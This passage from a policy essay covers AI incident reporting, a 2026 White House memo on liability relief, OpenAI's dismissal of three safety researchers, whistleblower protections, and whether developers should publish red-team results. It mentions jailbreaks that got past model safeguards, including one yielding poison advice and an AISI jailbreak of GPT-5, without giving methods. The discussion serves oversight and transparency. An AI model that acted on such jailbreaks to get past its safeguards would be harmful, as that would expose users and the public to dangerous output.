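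Companies may also hesitate to share what they learn with competitors for fear of breaking antitrust law. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would clarify how that law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a voluntary federal system for companies to report AI safety incidents.

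### The federal offer of lighter liability

The Trump administration first demanded reports and later began to offer something in return. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed liability exemptions for AI companies and told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold them "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

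The task force met again on November 12, and accounts of that meeting conflict. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, relays a Reuters report based on comments from an administration spokesperson. In that account, AI developers would get national standards for reporting incidents, while the group discussed legal relief for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) stresses that Reuters described possible approaches, not a rule or a new legal protection.

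Two other outlets reported a much broader offer. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, says the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, cites an unnamed official for the claim that agencies should limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. The Reuters account has a clearer source, so it seems safer to treat the November meeting as a discussion.

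A written policy followed on December 7. The White House told agencies to immediately review their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents, and to take lawful and necessary steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Stan (2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). The policy covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report.

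The memo gives AI developers limited protection from liability. It instructs federal agencies, so it doesn't stop California from suing OpenAI or a hacked company from claiming damages. Each agency still has to decide what relief it can lawfully offer. The memo is also about cybersecurity, so a developer that volunteered evidence of a biased hiring tool, or of a jailbreak that produced advice on poisons, might get nothing in return.

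A 2015 federal law offers firmer protection to companies that share certain information about cyber threats, including protection from lawsuits over the sharing. EconoTimes reports that the law expires on December 11, 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, the memo can't replace it, because a president can't cancel other people's right to sue.

Aviation shows how a narrower bargain can work. US pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, as long as the mistake was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. An AI version could waive the penalty for a failure that a company reports, but leave the company liable for any damage to outsiders. It should also exclude companies that ignored an earlier warning, since otherwise a company could test carelessly and rely on reporting to escape the penalty.

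### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are often the first to know that a published account is incomplete. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The Journal later identified the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the early coverage.

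OpenAI told the Journal that its investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. A week later, the researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports both sides of the argument that followed.

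Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, and gave no further details. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

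The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI's internal and external communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which the company's culture used to encourage. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". It hasn't said publicly what information the three shared or which rule they broke.

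The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could still send it a file that the agreement with METR didn't cover. Removing sensitive details doesn't resolve the dispute either, because the employee and the company may disagree about which details are sensitive. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for such rules, since a careless disclosure could expose customers' data or a working attack.

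The present evidence doesn't show who is right, but OpenAI could do more to support its account without revealing any secrets. It could say whether METR was entitled to the information, whether the three researchers had asked for permission, and whether it had fired other employees for similar breaches. The researchers' explanation would look much stronger if METR was entitled to the information and other staff had shared similar files without punishment. Evidence that the three had been told to stop and carried on would instead make OpenAI's explanation much stronger. An outside lawyer could examine the evidence and publish answers to only those questions.

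When a company dismisses three safety researchers, rightly or not, a colleague who can't find out what they did wrong may avoid even permitted conversations with an evaluator. The company could reduce that fear with little effort by publishing a list of what staff may share and whom they can ask when unsure.

Staff at these companies speak publicly about policy. Lau and colleagues report that in July more than 1,000 employees of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter suggesting that society might need a way to gain time to address emerging risks. Such a letter reveals no test results. Employees risk much more when they support a warning with a confidential document, but those warnings are also the most useful.

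### What whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another protected employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

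That list doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists, so sharing a file with METR probably wouldn't qualify by itself, however serious the danger. If the three researchers had also raised such a danger with their managers, SB 53 could protect that conversation. A researcher who sued would have to show that the protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway for a legitimate reason. Breaking the company's information rules could be such a reason, if OpenAI could prove the breach.

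The protection also excludes most contracted testers because it applies to employees. A contractor who reports a dangerous flaw to the attorney general would have to look for protection elsewhere. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally and monthly updates on the company's response, but this is of limited use to a vendor's staff.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager. It could protect an in-house tester who reported that a hiring tool illegally rejected older people, even though that harm isn't catastrophic. It probably wouldn't cover a report that a chatbot told cruel jokes, because the jokes may be legal. Federal trade secret law also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official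 or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking.

Whistleblower protections depend on where an employee works. British law protects workers who disclose dangers to health and safety. It can cover disclosures to an outside body, but under stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or regulator. The EU has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the House version of the annual defense bill would add whistleblower protections to an AI incident reporting program, but only in the Pentagon.

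In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for wider protection in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The independent organization would be particularly useful for red teaming, because an evaluator can often judge a technical warning faster than an attorney general's office can. A law could name a few approved evaluators, protect employees who give them information about serious risks, and require the evaluators to keep attack methods and personal data secret.

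### Does transparency require publishing red-team results?

In Microsoft's principles, transparency means being open about a system's limits, and red-team results are some of the best evidence of those limits a developer can offer. A developer that knows its safeguards fail in one language but publishes only its good results in English does not seem to have kept a promise to be transparent. The case for publishing such failures is strongest when people rely on the safeguard and can't test it themselves.

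Security specialists usually reply that attackers read system cards too. As with outside testers' reports, this justifies withholding a working attack, but not the number of attempts or the languages tested. Even a failure rate alone may help an attacker, for example by showing which safeguard to try first, so a company could delay publishing it for a few weeks while engineers work on the flaw, but not indefinitely.

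Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold some details of a test, but a weaker reason to withhold the results. A competitor could learn from a detailed test method, particularly one that took months to build, and publishing the questions can spoil a test if later models train on them. But reporting that a filter missed 2% of 5,000 attempts reveals very little about how the company built the model. An unfavorable score isn't a trade secret, though the company may fear losing customers to a competitor with a better one, and helping customers compare products is one purpose of transparency.

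Liability is the most difficult objection to requiring publication, because the legal risk can discourage testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voluntary test would save a company $4 million on average by finding flaws early. The test has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, and publishing that finding would add $30 million in expected legal costs. The expected cost of publishing is then $6 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the test. A rule that requires publication but not testing could therefore leave everyone knowing less about flaws.

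A company also takes a legal risk by skipping the test. After an accident, courts can order it to hand over internal records, and a jury may be harsher if the company avoided looking for an obvious danger. Lawmakers can require the test so that companies can't avoid bad news by not looking. They could also stop plaintiffs from using a prompt public report as the only proof of fault, while leaving the company responsible for harm it failed to prevent.

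Transparency therefore requires companies to publish their results in some form, but not every transcript. A reasonable minimum would be which harms were tested and which were knowingly left untested, the number of testers and attempts, the failure rates, and whether each serious failure remained at release. The company should also identify what it withheld and who outside the company has seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5 card met part of this standard. To meet the rest on AISI's jailbreak, OpenAI could have updated the card after the repair with the date of the retest and AISI's result.
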